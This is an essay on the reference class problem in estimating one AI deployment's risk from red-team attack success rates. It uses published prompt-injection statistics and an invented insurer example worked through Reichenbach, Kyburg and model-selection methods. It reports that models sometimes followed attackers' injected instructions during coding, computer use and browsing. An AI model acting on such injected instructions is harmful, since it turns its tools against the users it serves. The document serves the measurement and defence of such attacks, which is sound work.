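# Choosing a reference class when estimating the harm of one AI deployment from red-team results

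## The question and a worked case

Red-teaming is the practice of deliberately attacking an AI system to find out how it fails. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a systematic search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. Both people and automated systems do this work. Red teams often aim only to collect examples of bad behaviour, but increasingly they also make hundreds or thousands of attempts and publish the share that worked.

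It is difficult to use that share to judge one system in one use, because the system belongs to many groups at once and the groups have different shares. The group that most resembles it may contain only a few trials, or none. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

### How a red team arrives at a number

For statistical purposes, an attempt is a trial in which the system either does the unwanted thing or does not. A judge, which may be a person or another AI model, decides which happened. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the judge counts as successes.

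Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many studies divide by the number of attack goals rather than the number of trials, and count a goal as met if any one of several attempts at it worked. This can give a much higher figure for the same set of trials.

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the document describing its tests of the model, reports attempts to make the model follow an attacker's instructions during coding work. There were 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, or 8,000 in total. Without added safeguards, 0.56% of the attempts succeeded, but 13 of the 40 scenarios, about a third, had at least one success.

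Claude Opus 5 had other attack success rates in other settings, so no single figure describes it. When it operated a computer through the screen, 0.54% of attempts succeeded, almost the same as in coding, but every success came from one of the 14 scenarios. Each scenario again had 200 attempts, so the rate was about 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other thirteen. The overall rate of 0.54% was not close to the rate in any scenario. In web browsing, against a different set of attacks, the rate was 3.70%, and it fell to zero once Anthropic switched on its strongest safeguards.

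All of these statements describe what happened in a test. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish such descriptive claims from inferential ones, which go beyond the observed trials. In their medical example, if 65% of the patients on a new treatment survive for three years, that is a fact about those patients, but the doctor wants to know about the next patient.

### Why one deployment needs its own figure

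A deployment is a model used in one setting, with its own instructions, users, language and connections to other software. Whoever is responsible for it has to decide whether to launch it and how much protection to buy. An average over other people's systems helps with those decisions only as far as it applies to this deployment.

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. Red teams measure the attack success rate, which is only part of the probability. The expected harm also depends on how often anybody attacks and how much harm a successful attack does. But the success rate can determine whether a safeguard is worth buying. Suppose a company expects 100 attacks in a year and each successful one costs it €10,000. If 1% of attacks succeed, the expected loss is €10,000. If 5% succeed, it is €50,000. A safeguard that stops every attack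 and costs €30,000 is worth buying at the 5% rate but not at the 1% rate.

The company wants a single-case probability, meaning the probability of an outcome in one particular case, but it has only the frequencies of outcomes in groups of cases.

### John Smith's many classes

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, trace the reference class problem to the English logician John Venn, who published on it in 1866. Venn's example asks whether John Smith, a thirty-year-old man who lives in India and has cancer, will be alive in a year. Venn supposes that 98 in 100 men of thirty live another year, 90 in 100 residents of India do, and 20 in 100 men with cancer do. John Smith belongs to all three groups. Each is a reference class for him, meaning a set of cases that somebody uses to judge one case by how often an outcome occurs in the set.

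Inferring a probability for one member of such a class from the frequency in the class is called direct inference. In *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, the philosopher Thorn gives the example that 5% of dogs have fleas, so the probability that the neighbour's dog Flint has fleas is 0.05. Insurers, weather forecasters and doctors routinely reason this way. But Flint is also a dachshund, a small dog and a brown dog, and the frequency of fleas may differ between these classes.

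Venn saw that nothing about John Smith himself settles which class to use, because Smith has indefinitely many attributes and each places him in another class. The choice matters with statistical truths, since all three of Venn's proportions can be true and still lead to very different expectations about Smith. General truths do not cause this problem. If no man with this cancer lives five years, then Smith will not, and no truth about residents of India can contradict that.

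Venn agreed, within limits, that one should use the class most like John Smith. A narrower class has members who resemble him more, but it has fewer of them, and estimating a frequency requires enough members. A class of people exactly like John Smith contains only John Smith. So one drops attributes to gain members, and stops when a further gain in numbers would no longer make up for the loss in likeness. Where to stop depends partly on which statistics exist.

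A doctor who knew about the cancer and still quoted the figure of 98 in 100 would be making an obvious mistake. Under the principle of total evidence, a probability that somebody uses for belief or action must take account of everything relevant that they know. The doctor therefore has to consider the cancer, but applying the principle does not provide the missing statistics on thirty-year-old residents of India who have it.

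### Three things that "a single instance" can mean

In Venn's example it is clear what the single case is: one man, one year. With an AI system it is less clear, and people who talk about the risk of "a single instance" may have any of these in mind:

- One attack attempt. Somebody attacks the system once, and the attack works or fails.
- One user session. A customer opens the assistant, does some business and leaves. The session may contain no attack, or one, or several by the same persistent person.
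- One deployment over a period, for example a company's assistant over its first year. This takes in all the sessions and all the attacks, and the natural question is whether at least one attack succeeds, or how many do.

The probabilities can differ greatly. On a benchmark that Anthropic used for the same system card, an attacker had a 0.2% chance of success against Claude Opus 5 with one attempt and a 2.0% chance within fifteen attempts. Estimating the probability for a session or a year from the probability for one attempt requires information beyond the success rate, such as how often attacks arrive and whether an attacker who has failed can return with a better attack.

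### An invented case

The following case and its numbers are invented. An insurer plans to launch an assistant that talks to customers in Spanish. The assistant has tool access, so besides writing answers, it can use other software, for example to open a customer's file or change a payment. It runs on a model from an outside developer. The developer's red team has attacked many versions of this model, but nobody has tested the insurer's assistant.

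| Class | What it contains | Attempts | Successes | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All attempts | 5,000 | 100 | 2% |
| B | Attempts on versions with tool access | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| C | Attempts in languages other than English | 500 | 5 | 1% |
| D | Attempts with both features | 12 | 0 | 0% |
| E | Attempts on the insurer's assistant | 0 | – | – |

The scale is realistic. In a chart of success rates for browser use, Anthropic based each figure on roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts.

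The question is how likely the next attack on the insurer's assistant is to succeed. The attack is in Spanish. "Single instance" here means one attempt.

B and C both lie inside A, and they overlap in D. A can be divided into four parts that do not overlap. Of the 4,112 attempts in English on versions without tools, 75 succeeded (1.8%). Of the 388 in English on versions with tools, 20 succeeded (5.2%). Of the 488 in other languages on versions without tools, 5 succeeded (1.0%). The remaining twelve attempts, in other languages on versions with tools, make up D.

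The frequencies of 2%, 5%, 1% and 0% are all correct, and the next attack on the assistant fits all four classes, but each frequency is flawed as an answer.

The 2% comes mostly from attempts in English on versions without tools, which make up 82% of the total. It also depends on how the red team chose to divide its attempts. If half of them had been on versions with tools, and the rates with and without tools had stayed the same, the overall figure would have been about 3.4%, with no change in the model. The 5% is specific to versions with tools, but 388 of its 400 attempts were in English. The 1% is specific to the language, but 488 of its 500 attempts were on versions without tools.

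Class D has both features and is a clean result, meaning that no attempt succeeded, but the test had only twelve attempts. Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team finding nothing does not mean the risk is low, particularly if the team had little access or few resources. They add that the number of rounds of attack and the model's access to tools can change what a team finds. Class E, the class the insurer cares about, is empty.

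Could one combine the 5% and the 1%? Tool access goes with more successes in this data and other languages go with fewer, but the two totals leave open what happens when the features occur together. Before anyone looked at D separately, the totals for B and C were compatible with anything from no successes to five among its twelve attempts, that is, with any rate from 0% to 42%. (Venn ran into the same obstacle with a consumptive Englishman who was thinking of going to Madeira.)

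Totals occasionally settle more than this. Roth and Tolbert quote a puzzle about a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 10 of whom paid to get in. The spectators included 10 boy scouts, 9 of whom paid, and 3 Canadians, 2 of whom paid. Alfred is the only person there who is both. The probability that he paid seems to be 1%, 90% or 67%, depending on the class, and Roth and Tolbert use the puzzle to show what happens when the narrowest class has no data. But nine scouts and two Canadians make eleven, and there were only ten payers, so one payer was both a scout and a Canadian, and that must be Alfred. The puzzle therefore also illustrates total evidence, since the counts taken together give the right answer and none of the three frequencies does. The insurer can't make a similar deduction, because the attempts in the table, however one adds them up, place no limit on what would happen in E.

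It is also unclear whether attacks by strangers on a live service belong in the same reference class as a red team's attempts. Even if they do, the insurer still needs a way to use the table to judge the next attack. There are four main views on how to do this.

The narrowest-class view, which Thorn traces to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is that one should use the frequency from the narrowest class with enough unbiased observations to give a usable estimate. On the interval view, associated with the philosopher Henry Kyburg, thin or conflicting data justify only a range of probabilities, which may be wide. Statisticians who favour partial pooling estimate a small class from its own data and data from related classes, weighting each source by how informative it is. A fourth view, which Roth and Tolbert take of predictions about individuals, is that a single case has no uniquely correct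 probability, or at least none that a finite amount of data can single out.

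## Does total evidence select the narrowest class?

Hans Reichenbach held that probabilities belong to classes of events and that a single event, strictly speaking, has none. He still needed a number for one patient or one coin toss. Hempel (1968) explains in *Maximal Specificity and Lawlikeness in Probabilistic Explanation* that Reichenbach gave the single case a "weight" instead of a probability, which was the estimated frequency in the narrowest class with reliable statistics.

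This rule has several advantages. In Venn's example, it changes the doctor's estimate from 98 in 100 to 20 in 100 when the doctor learns that John Smith has cancer. It doesn't rely on hunches about Smith, so two people with the same records reach the same figure, which is useful when an insurer and a developer would each prefer a different answer. Because it requires reliable statistics, it also doesn't narrow the class to Smith alone. If the insurer in the worked case knew that the next attack would hit a version with tool access but didn't know the language, then under the rule it should use 5% rather than 2%, and few people would disagree.

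Many philosophers since Venn have accepted some form of the rule that we should prefer the narrower reference class. Thorn, in *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes*, observes that they have taken little care to argue for it, probably because it already seems so plausible. The principle of total evidence needs another premise to justify the rule. It requires us to take account of everything relevant, and a narrower class reflects more information, but it doesn't follow from this alone that we should use the narrower class.

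### Total evidence and free information

Rudolf Carnap, the philosopher most closely associated with the principle of total evidence, stated it in terms of conditional probability. A person starts with a prior, which is her set of probabilities before the evidence comes in. If E is everything she then learns, her new probability for a hypothesis h should be the one that her prior gave to h on the supposition that E is true:

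P_new(h) = P_prior(h | E)

The principle rules out ignoring relevant evidence that one already has. Suppes (1966), in *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*, discusses two inferences that start from different age brackets and reach conflicting results about whether a man called Jones will live at least another fifteen years. Both are illegitimate because their premises together put Jones between fifty-five and sixty, and neither inference uses that. Suppes adds that if Jones is a personal acquaintance, it may be impossible to lay out everything one knows about him. The engineers who built the insurer's assistant may likewise be unable to lay out everything they know about it.

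The philosopher A. J. Ayer challenged theories of probability like Carnap's to explain why anyone should use all of the evidence. Suppose the probability of rain is 0.6 given the clouds, and 0.3 given the clouds and the wind. Both statements are true, so what is wrong with acting on the first? I. J. Good replied in 1967 with a theorem that a coherent agent always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and *Janina Hosiasson and the value of evidence* (2024) identifies a 1931 paper by Hosiasson as another forerunner.

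The proof is short. Let EU(a) be the expected utility of an act a, and EU(a | e) its expected utility after an observation with result e. For every act, EU(a) is the average of EU(a | e) over the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Someone who decides without looking gets the largest of these averages. Someone who looks first can choose the best act for each result, and so gets the average of the largest values:

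Σ P(e) · max EU(a | e) ≥ max EU(a)

Looking at the result cannot make the expected outcome worse, because the act that seemed best beforehand is still available whatever the result is. It improves the expected outcome if some result would lead to a different and better choice.

The €30,000 safeguard from the earlier example is worth buying if 5% of attacks succeed but not if 1% do. If the company thinks these two rates are equally likely, its expected loss without the safeguard is €30,000, the average of €10,000 at the 1% rate and €50,000 at the 5% rate, so it is indifferent about buying. If a free test would reveal the true rate, the company could go without the safeguard at 1%, expecting to lose €10,000, and buy it for €30,000 at 5%. Its expected cost would then be €20,000, so the test is worth €10,000 to it.

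Good's result holds only if observing doesn't itself lower the person's utility, the observation doesn't affect the events on which the acts depend, and the person updates in Carnap's way. Even then, the improvement is an expected one, judged by the person's own prior. Two companies with different priors could get very different estimates from the same test results, and Good's guarantee would hold for both. The theorem is therefore a good reason to look at class D and the tool-access results before deciding, but it doesn't determine which estimate the insurer should draw from them.

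### The missing premise

Thorn gives an example in which Carnap's principle does not imply the narrowest-class rule. Suppose that a person's complete evidence consists of four facts: 60% of the members of R have some property, 90% of the members of R′ have it, R′ lies inside R, and c is a member of R′. Under the narrowest-class rule, the probability that c has the property is 0.9. Under Carnap's principle, it is whatever the person's prior assigned on the supposition of all four facts, which could equally be 0.6 or 0.2. Thorn allows that rational priors may have a structure that produces the rule, but that would require a separate argument.

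The philosopher John Pollock remarked in 1990 that the preference for narrower classes is "a kind of" total evidence requirement. Thorn replies that this may be so. The two need not disagree, since preferring narrower classes can be one way of respecting total evidence without following from it.

The gap closes if one assumes that c is no different, as far as one can tell, from a random member of R′. Suppose that R′ has 100 members, 90 of which have the property, and that one regards all 100 as equally likely to have it. The 100 probabilities must add up to 90, so each is 0.9. Anyone who reasons from a class to a case makes this assumption about the case, and Thorn calls it an open problem to specify when it is reasonable. A person who suspects that c is unusual can decline to make it and still obey Carnap. An insurer might well suspect that an attack is unusual if the attacker had a reason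 for targeting the insurer's assistant.

Hempel came to the question through the theory of explanation. In an earlier essay he had called his requirement of maximal specificity a "rough substitute" for total evidence, but he withdrew that claim in 1968. His example is another Jones, who has caught the malaria parasite and also carries the sickle-cell gene from one parent. Suppose 90% of infected people develop malaria and 95% of people with the gene do not. Then one could use true premises to explain either Jones's falling ill, by his infection, or his staying well, by his gene. To exclude this, Hempel required that a statistic about a class can explain what happened to Jones only if the same probability holds in every narrower class he is known to belong to. The 90% figure fails this test because only 5% of infected people with the gene fall ill, while the 95% figure passes because infection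 doesn't change the chance that someone with the gene stays well.

By 1968 Hempel thought that maximal specificity and total evidence apply to different questions. Total evidence applies to how strongly we should believe that Jones stayed well, and that probability is 1 if his doctor has already confirmed it. Maximal specificity applies to how strongly the laws that explain his staying well gave reason to expect it. That probability is 0.95, even if everyone is certain that he is healthy.

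Hempel treated Reichenbach's rule as a rule about belief. He called it Reichenbach's version of the total evidence requirement because it determines which parts of the evidence count and how to turn them into a number. This is close to Pollock's remark and fairly describes the rule's purpose, but Thorn objects that a different rule could serve the same purpose.

The two requirements also differ in practice, because Hempel's needs a known probability for the class defined by all of Jones's relevant features, while Reichenbach's can be applied with whatever statistics exist. Suppose someone attacks the insurer's assistant in Spanish and fails. Attempts failed 95% of the time in class B and 99% of the time in class C, but under Hempel's requirement neither figure explains the failure, because nobody has established the rate for class D.

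### Whether one prior can obey the rule

In 2022 the philosopher Jon Williamson made a more damaging criticism. He argued that the rule, as people naturally apply it, is inconsistent if all of a person's conditional probabilities have to come from one prior. Schurz sets out the example in a reply. Cheesewright is a man of twenty-one. Of men his age, 17% get a cough, but among those with tuberculosis it is 97%. Somebody who knows both figures and applies the rule seems to arrive at the following probabilities that Cheesewright gets a cough:

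- 0.97 on learning that he has tuberculosis
- 0.17 on learning that he does not
- 0.17 on learning neither

If we don't know whether a man is ill, the probability we assign him must be a weighted average of the probability if he is ill and the probability if he is not. If s is the probability that Cheesewright has tuberculosis, then 0.17 = 0.97s + 0.17(1 − s). This is true only if s is zero, so the three figures are inconsistent for anyone who thinks Cheesewright might have the disease.

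Schurz is right to give up the 0.17 for a man without tuberculosis. If the rate is 97% among those with the disease and 17% overall, it must be below 17% among the rest. If 1% of men of twenty-one had tuberculosis, for example, the rate among the others would be about 16.2%. Someone who knows that Cheesewright doesn't have tuberculosis knows that he belongs to this narrower class and that its rate is below 17%, so using 17% for him misapplies the rule.

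Williamson had considered this solution and objected that it would stop the rule from ever applying to anyone. Cheesewright will always lack some features that raise the chance of a cough. If knowing that he lacks tuberculosis is enough to displace the 17%, then it seems that merely knowing he lacks some such feature should displace it too. Schurz replies that only specific facts about Cheesewright, such as that he has or lacks a particular disease, should displace a frequency. The general information should not count, because Cheesewright also lacks some features that lower the chance of a cough, so one could argue in the same way that the probability should go up.

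This seems right about information that everybody has anyway, but less convincing when the information is one-sided and substantial. Suppose an engineer tells the insurer that most of the successful attacks in class B exploited one software connection that the insurer's assistant doesn't have, and that the connection's name is confidential. The insurer cannot place its assistant in any class with a known frequency, but it would be odd to go on using 5%.

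Schurz's revised rule allows for such cases because it replaces the known frequency with an estimate of the frequency among cases that share everything one knows about the individual. Williamson's more radical solution is to drop the requirement that a single prior supply the probabilities for every possible body of evidence, so the three figures for Cheesewright no longer have to be jointly consistent. Schurz considers this a drastic way to avoid a contradiction that careful application of the rule already avoids. But the revised rule doesn't specify how to make the estimate, which is the hard part for the insurer.

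Schurz also complains that Williamson speaks of evidence "determining" a frequency. The finding that 17 of 100 men got a cough is a fact about a sample. Anyone who concludes from it that about 17% of all men of that age get a cough has already made an inductive inference, which can be wrong. The 5% for tool access is also a sample frequency.

### An argument from accuracy

Since total evidence does not deliver the rule, Thorn defends it on other grounds: people who follow it end up with more accurate probabilities.

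Measuring accuracy requires a scoring rule, which gives points according to how well a stated probability matches what happened. S(r, 1) is the score for stating probability r for an event that occurred, and S(r, 0) is the score if it did not occur. A scoring rule is proper if a person whose real probability is s cannot expect a better score by stating something else, so that s · S(r, 1) + (1 − s) · S(r, 0) is highest when r = s. The negative of the squared error and the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome are both proper scores.

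Thorn considers a population divided into the finest classes one can tell apart, and only policies that give the same probability to every case in a class. This excludes an oracle that knows the answers. The restriction is reasonable because anyone who could treat two cases differently could tell them apart. Thorn's first theorem is that, under any proper scoring rule, no such policy gets a better total score on any class than the policy of using that class's own frequency. If the rule is strictly proper, meaning that reporting one's actual probability is the only way to get the best expected score, any other policy does worse on at least one class.

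The reason is simple. Take a class of N cases in which a share p have the outcome. A policy that says r about all of them earns a total of

N · [p · S(r, 1) + (1 − p) · S(r, 0)]

The part in brackets is the expression from the definition of a proper score, with p in place of s, so it is highest when r = p.

Thorn extends the result to cases that one can describe only broadly, such as an attack on a version with tools when the attack's language is unknown. The best probability for such a case is the frequency in the narrowest class to which one can assign it. A further extension replaces known frequencies with expected ones, which are averages over the frequencies one considers possible. Following the rule then maximises expected accuracy, but only according to the probabilities used in those averages.

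These results are strong, but they depend on several conditions, the first of which concerns the scoring rule. The theorem fails under absolute error, which is not a proper scoring rule. In a class with a 10% rate, always forecasting 0.1 gives an average absolute error of 0.18, while always forecasting 0 gives only 0.10. Thorn concedes that someone who finds this kind of scoring attractive may not be persuaded by the theorem. That person would have to accept, however, that the best forecast for a 10% risk is 0.

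The theorem also compares total scores over all members of a class, or expected scores for a member picked at random. One might object that some cases matter more than others. Thorn answers that if one can recognise the important cases, they already form a class of their own, to which the theorem applies. This answer works for observable features, but it does not help if the attacks that reach the insurer differ from the red team's attempts in ways that nobody recorded.

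The condition that causes the most trouble in practice is knowing the frequency in each of the narrowest classes. A red team can only estimate these frequencies from samples, and the samples in those classes are small.

### How many trials make a class supported

Reichenbach's rule requires reliable statistics, and the philosopher Alan Hájek has objected that "reliable" is vague. We can use the accuracy argument to make the term more precise.

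Suppose 10% of attempts succeed in one half of a class and 30% in the other, so the rate for the whole class is 20%. If we score each prediction by its squared error, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0, then predicting the true rate p gives an average squared error of p(1 − p). Predicting 20% for every attempt gives 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Predicting 10% in one half and 30% in the other gives the average of 0.09 and 0.21, which is 0.15. As Thorn's theorem implies, the narrower classes do better, here by 0.01.

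Next, suppose we don't know the two rates and have to estimate each from n attempts. Sampling error adds p(1 − p)/n to the squared error on average, or 0.15/n over the two halves. Narrowing now gives an error of 0.15 + 0.15/n, compared with 0.16 for the known rate of the whole class, so it reduces the error only if n is above 15.

With ten attempts in each half, ignoring a real and large difference between the halves gives a more accurate estimate. If the rate for the whole class is also estimated from the same 2n attempts, it has some sampling error too, and narrowing is more accurate once each half has at least eight attempts.

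The threshold rises quickly when the rates are low and close together. If two halves have rates of 1% and 3%, and the overall rate is known to be 2%, the threshold is 195 attempts for each half. Many red-team results are in this range.

This suggests calling a class "supported" if its own sample frequency gives a smaller expected error than the frequency of the next wider class. Averaged over the results that class D's 12 attempts might produce, D's own frequency beats the 2% from class A only if the true rate in D is above about 11% or below about 0.3%. If the true rate were 5%, the 2% would be off by three percentage points but would still be the better estimate unless D had at least 53 attempts.

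Whether D is supported depends on how far its true rate is from 2%, which is what the insurer is trying to find out. Hájek's complaint therefore has some force even after the calculation. One can say how many attempts are enough for a difference of a given size, but no single number of attempts makes a class reliable.

Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, avoids the circle by counting a class as usable if it has enough cases for a reliable estimate. One judges reliability by the estimate's standard deviation or by a confidence interval, a range that reflects how much the result could vary by chance, and both depend only on the class's own data. In Franklin's example, 18 of 20 cars on a surveillance video went through a red light, so the estimated chance that the defendant's car did is 90%. The uncertainty shrinks with the square root of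 the number of cars, so halving it takes four times as many. Somebody still has to decide how much uncertainty is too much, but the break-even calculation at least connects that decision to the alternative of using a wider, less similar class.

Neither test detects bias. A thousand attempts in D would be a poor guide if the red team had used only weak attacks.

### Choosing the class by model selection

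Courts have a similar problem, complicated by each side wanting a different class. *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem* (Cheng 2009) mentions several legal uses of statistics, from the rarity of a DNA profile to the likelihood that a defendant will reoffend. In the best-known case, which Franklin describes, a court had to sentence Charles Shonubi for smuggling heroin. The guidelines required an estimate of how much he had carried through New York's Kennedy Airport on seven earlier trips. The court used the average amount found on Nigerian smugglers at that airport in the same period. Shonubi also worked as a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge. Nobody proposed using the average for toll collectors, but it is not obvious what principle excludes that class.

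In *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem* (2009), Cheng proposes to treat the choice of a class as a choice between statistical models. A broad class corresponds to a simple model, with one rate for everybody. Narrower classes correspond to models with more rates. A model with more rates always fits past data at least as well, but some of the improvement comes from fitting accidents of the sample, and it will predict new cases worse if this goes too far. Statisticians have criteria for striking the balance. Akaike's information criterion, which Cheng suggests among others, is

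AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

where k is the number of rates the model has to estimate and L is the probability of the observed data under the fitted model. The model with the lowest value wins, so another rate is worth adding only if it raises ln L by more than 1.

For the class with two halves, AIC leads to much the same choices as the break-even calculation, but it doesn't require knowing the true rates. If the red team sees 1 success in 10 attempts in one half and 3 in 10 in the other, fitting separate rates raises ln L by about 0.65, and AIC selects the common rate. If it sees 2 in 20 and 6 in 20, the increase is about 1.3, and AIC selects separate rates.

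Applying AIC to the insurer's 5,000 attempts gives the following.

| Model | Rates or effects to estimate | Prediction for the next attack | AIC above the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rate for all attempts (class A) | 1 | 2.0% | 13.1 |
| Separate rates by language (class C) | 2 | 1.0% | 11.7 |
| Separate rates by tool access (class B) | 2 | 5.0% | 0.4 |
| Tools and language each change the odds by a fixed factor | 3 | 2.7% | 0 |
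| Separate rates for all four parts (class D) | 4 | 0% | 1.3 |

This is progress in one respect, because tool access clearly matters and a model that ignores it does badly. If B and C were the only classes proposed, as when two lawyers each argue for one, Cheng's method would favour B by a wide margin.

But the three best models are within 1.3 of each other, and statisticians usually regard differences below about 2 as too small to mean much. Those models predict 0%, 2.7% and 5% for the next attack. The scores measure how well each model predicts all 5,000 attempts, and only 12 of these were in the class the insurer cares about, so a model can be quite wrong about D and still score almost as well. The model with the lowest score also doesn't take any single class's frequency as its estimate. It estimates D from the other classes, which is closer to the idea that estimates for small classes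 should draw on data from larger ones than to Reichenbach's rule.

Franklin has a different doubt about model selection by AIC. He calls it a respectable option but arguably not well grounded in theory, because statisticians disagree about why simpler models should predict better. He prefers to start by finding the relevant features, which are those that correlate with the outcome and add information to the features already in use. The ideal class then consists of the cases that share all the relevant features. One improvement on Reichenbach's wording is that this rule avoids wasting data by narrowing a class by an irrelevant attribute. For the insurer, if both tool access and language are relevant, the ideal class is D, which is too small.

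### When two classes overlap

Hájek's other objection to the rule is that narrowness only partially orders classes. Classes B and C are both narrower than A, but neither lies inside the other, so neither is the narrower one. B has fewer attempts than C (400 versus 500), but that does not make it narrower, because the members of a smaller class do not necessarily have more in common with the case.

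Two reference classes can support opposite advice about the same person. Venn supposes that nine out of ten English people suffer from living in Madeira and that nine out of ten people with consumption (tuberculosis) benefit from it. John Smith is English and has consumption, and his doctor must decide whether to send him there. Both figures can be true, and they apply equally to Smith. Venn concluded that the doctor cannot decide without further data.

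Franklin discusses a similar puzzle about whether a Texan philosopher is a millionaire when 99% of Texans and 1% of philosophers are. He calls the general problem unsolved. When the figures for the overlapping classes are close, the choice between them makes little difference. When they conflict, he thinks that any way of combining them is unreliable, and that people may have to argue from outside knowledge about which feature matters more. The insurer's 5% and 1% differ by enough to matter, since a gap of that size decided whether the safeguard was worth buying.

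Reichenbach knew that his rule did not always yield a single answer. When two classes overlap, he recommended using the class of cases that belong to both, and collecting statistics on that class if they were missing. In *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, Thorn notes that many follow Reichenbach in holding that we may draw no inference until we have those statistics, and argues against this view.

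Collecting the data is more realistic for a red team than it was for Venn's doctor. Nobody could send several hundred consumptive English people to Madeira as a test, but Anthropic's testers made 200 attempts at each of their coding scenarios. If the true rate in D is 3%, an estimate from 400 attempts would typically be off by a little under one percentage point, which is precise enough to tell 1% from 5%. These attempts cost money, so Good's theorem is not enough on its own to justify them. A company that thinks rates of 1% and 5% equally likely could reasonably pay up to €10,000 for a perfect answer, and somewhat less for 400 attempts. If the insurer pays for new attempts, it should make them on its own assistant in Spanish, because each one would then add to the data for class E as well as class D.

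## The view that thin or conflicting data support only an interval

Until somebody makes those attempts, the insurer has 5% from one class, 1% from another, and no way to choose between them under Reichenbach's rule. Henry Kyburg thought a person in this position could still have a probability if it could be a range instead of a single number. He developed this idea, called evidential probability, over decades, later with the computer scientist Choh Man Teng.

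Kyburg and Teng (2001), in *Evidential Probability*, start from two ideas. The first is that probabilities should reflect frequencies in the world, which rules out estimates based on a personal prior. The second, the principle of total evidence, is that the probability of a specific event should depend on everything we know about that event. On Kyburg's view, the same evidence gives everyone the same probability, whereas Good's theorem allows companies with different priors to disagree.

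### Frequencies known only roughly

On Kyburg's view in *Objective Probability*, a frequency can apply to the insurer's assistant even if the assistant is unique, because every event is unique and also belongs to kinds. His example is whether his friend Sam will be at home tonight, which depends on what films are on and whether Sam has an exam tomorrow. Someone who has known Sam for years still has a rough idea of how often he goes out on week-nights. That knowledge is vaguer than what we know about coins, but Kyburg warns that knowing many things about Sam does not excuse guessing wildly.

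Kyburg first states a rule much like Reichenbach's. This rule gives no probability when we know a frequency only approximately, or when two overlapping classes have conflicting frequencies, so Kyburg instead records each frequency as lying between two bounds. Every class then has a statistic, even class E, for which the insurer knows only that the frequency lies between 0 and 100%. Exact probabilities become a special case that requires exact statistical knowledge, which *Knowledge and Uncertainty*, another of Kyburg's papers, calls unrealistic.

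The bounds can come from confidence intervals. A 95% confidence procedure produces ranges that contain the true rate at least 95% of the time. Kyburg accepts such a range as part of what one knows if one can tolerate a risk of error of up to 5%.

### The three rules

Two intervals conflict, in Kyburg's sense, if neither lies inside the other. The ranges 20–40% and 30–50% conflict even though they overlap, while 20–50% and 30–40% do not. Wallmann (2017), in *A Bayesian Solution to the Conflict of Narrowness and Precision*, sets out Kyburg and Teng's rules as follows:

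- Specificity: if one class lies inside another and their intervals conflict, use the narrower class.
- Precision: if their intervals do not conflict, use the tighter interval, even if it comes from the wider class.
- Combination: if neither class lies inside the other, use the range from the lowest bound to the highest.

The first step is specificity. One starts with the narrowest class and removes every wider class whose interval conflicts with it, then repeats this with the next narrowest remaining class until no class conflicts with a wider one. The second step, precision, removes the looser intervals, and the third, combination, merges what remains.

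The precision rule departs most from Reichenbach. In Wallmann's example, 27.3% of Austrian men smoke, and all we know about those aged thirty-two is that between 20% and 50% of them do. Kyburg and Teng would use 27.3% for Roland, who is thirty-two, because the vaguer statistic gives no reason to think that men of his age are different. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* also uses the less specific class for a bird called Tweety, because that class gives the tighter interval.

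The rules are explicit enough for a computer to apply, and Loui's *Computing Reference Classes* describes a first implementation. Kyburg's earlier system was harder to use, and he admitted in Kyburg (1983) that it had been difficult to be sure when one had found the right reference class.

How much to widen the range when classes conflict is partly a matter of choice. In *A Modification to Evidential Probability*, Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg consider some berries that belong to four classes. Between 70% and 90% of red berries are good to eat, as are 70–75% of berries from a certain region, 35–45% of soft berries and 30–50% of berries picked on a rainy day. Kyburg's previous rule gave a range of 30–90%. The modified rule drops any interval that contains a narrower one, which leaves 70–75% and 35–45% and gives a range of 35–75%. They thought that conflicting evidence should weaken a conclusion,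 but that weak evidence should not undermine stronger evidence that it is consistent with.

### The insurer's interval

These are the 95% intervals for the insurer's classes, from the narrowest class to the widest:

| Class | Successes | 95% interval | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| E, the insurer's assistant | 0 of 0 | 0–100% | Precision removes it |
| D, tools and another language | 0 of 12 | 0–26% | Precision removes it |
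| B, tools | 20 of 400 | 3.1–7.6% | Kept |
| C, another language | 5 of 500 | 0.3–2.3% | Kept |
| A, all attempts | 100 of 5,000 | 1.6–2.4% | Specificity removes it |

E and D conflict with nothing, because their intervals contain all the tighter ones. B conflicts with A because their intervals do not overlap. C also narrowly conflicts with A, because its interval starts lower and ends slightly lower. Either conflict is enough to remove A. Precision then removes E and D. B and C remain. Neither interval lies inside the other, and combining them gives a range from about 0.3% to 7.6%.

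*Probabilistic Logics and Probabilistic Networks* (Haenni, Romeijn and colleagues, 2008) states the system somewhat differently, adding a rule that favours statistics on several features jointly over statistics on one of them, but it gives the same range here. With 99% intervals, the range would instead be about 0.2% to 8.5%.

For the company that expects 100 attacks and loses €10,000 to each one that succeeds, this range means an expected loss of €3,000 to €76,000. A safeguard that stops every attack is clearly worth buying at €2,000 and clearly too expensive at €80,000. At €30,000, it pays for itself only if more than 3% of attacks succeed, and 3% is inside the range. The company's data therefore do not settle whether to buy it at that price, and a single estimate of 2.7% or 5% would have hidden this.

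The range is wide mainly because B and C disagree, and only partly because the samples are small. With ten times as many attempts in both classes and the same success rates, it would still run from about 0.7% to 5.7%. Attempts in class D would help narrow it much more than additional English attacks on versions with tools, because an informative result in D could override B, C or both.

The range also does not bound the true rate, because the rates in B and C do not determine the rate in their overlap. The rules give an upper figure of 7.6%, but the twelve clean attempts in D are compatible with a rate of 20%. An insurer would be misusing the rules if it treated 7.6% as a safe upper limit for its assistant.

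### Small changes that move the answer a long way

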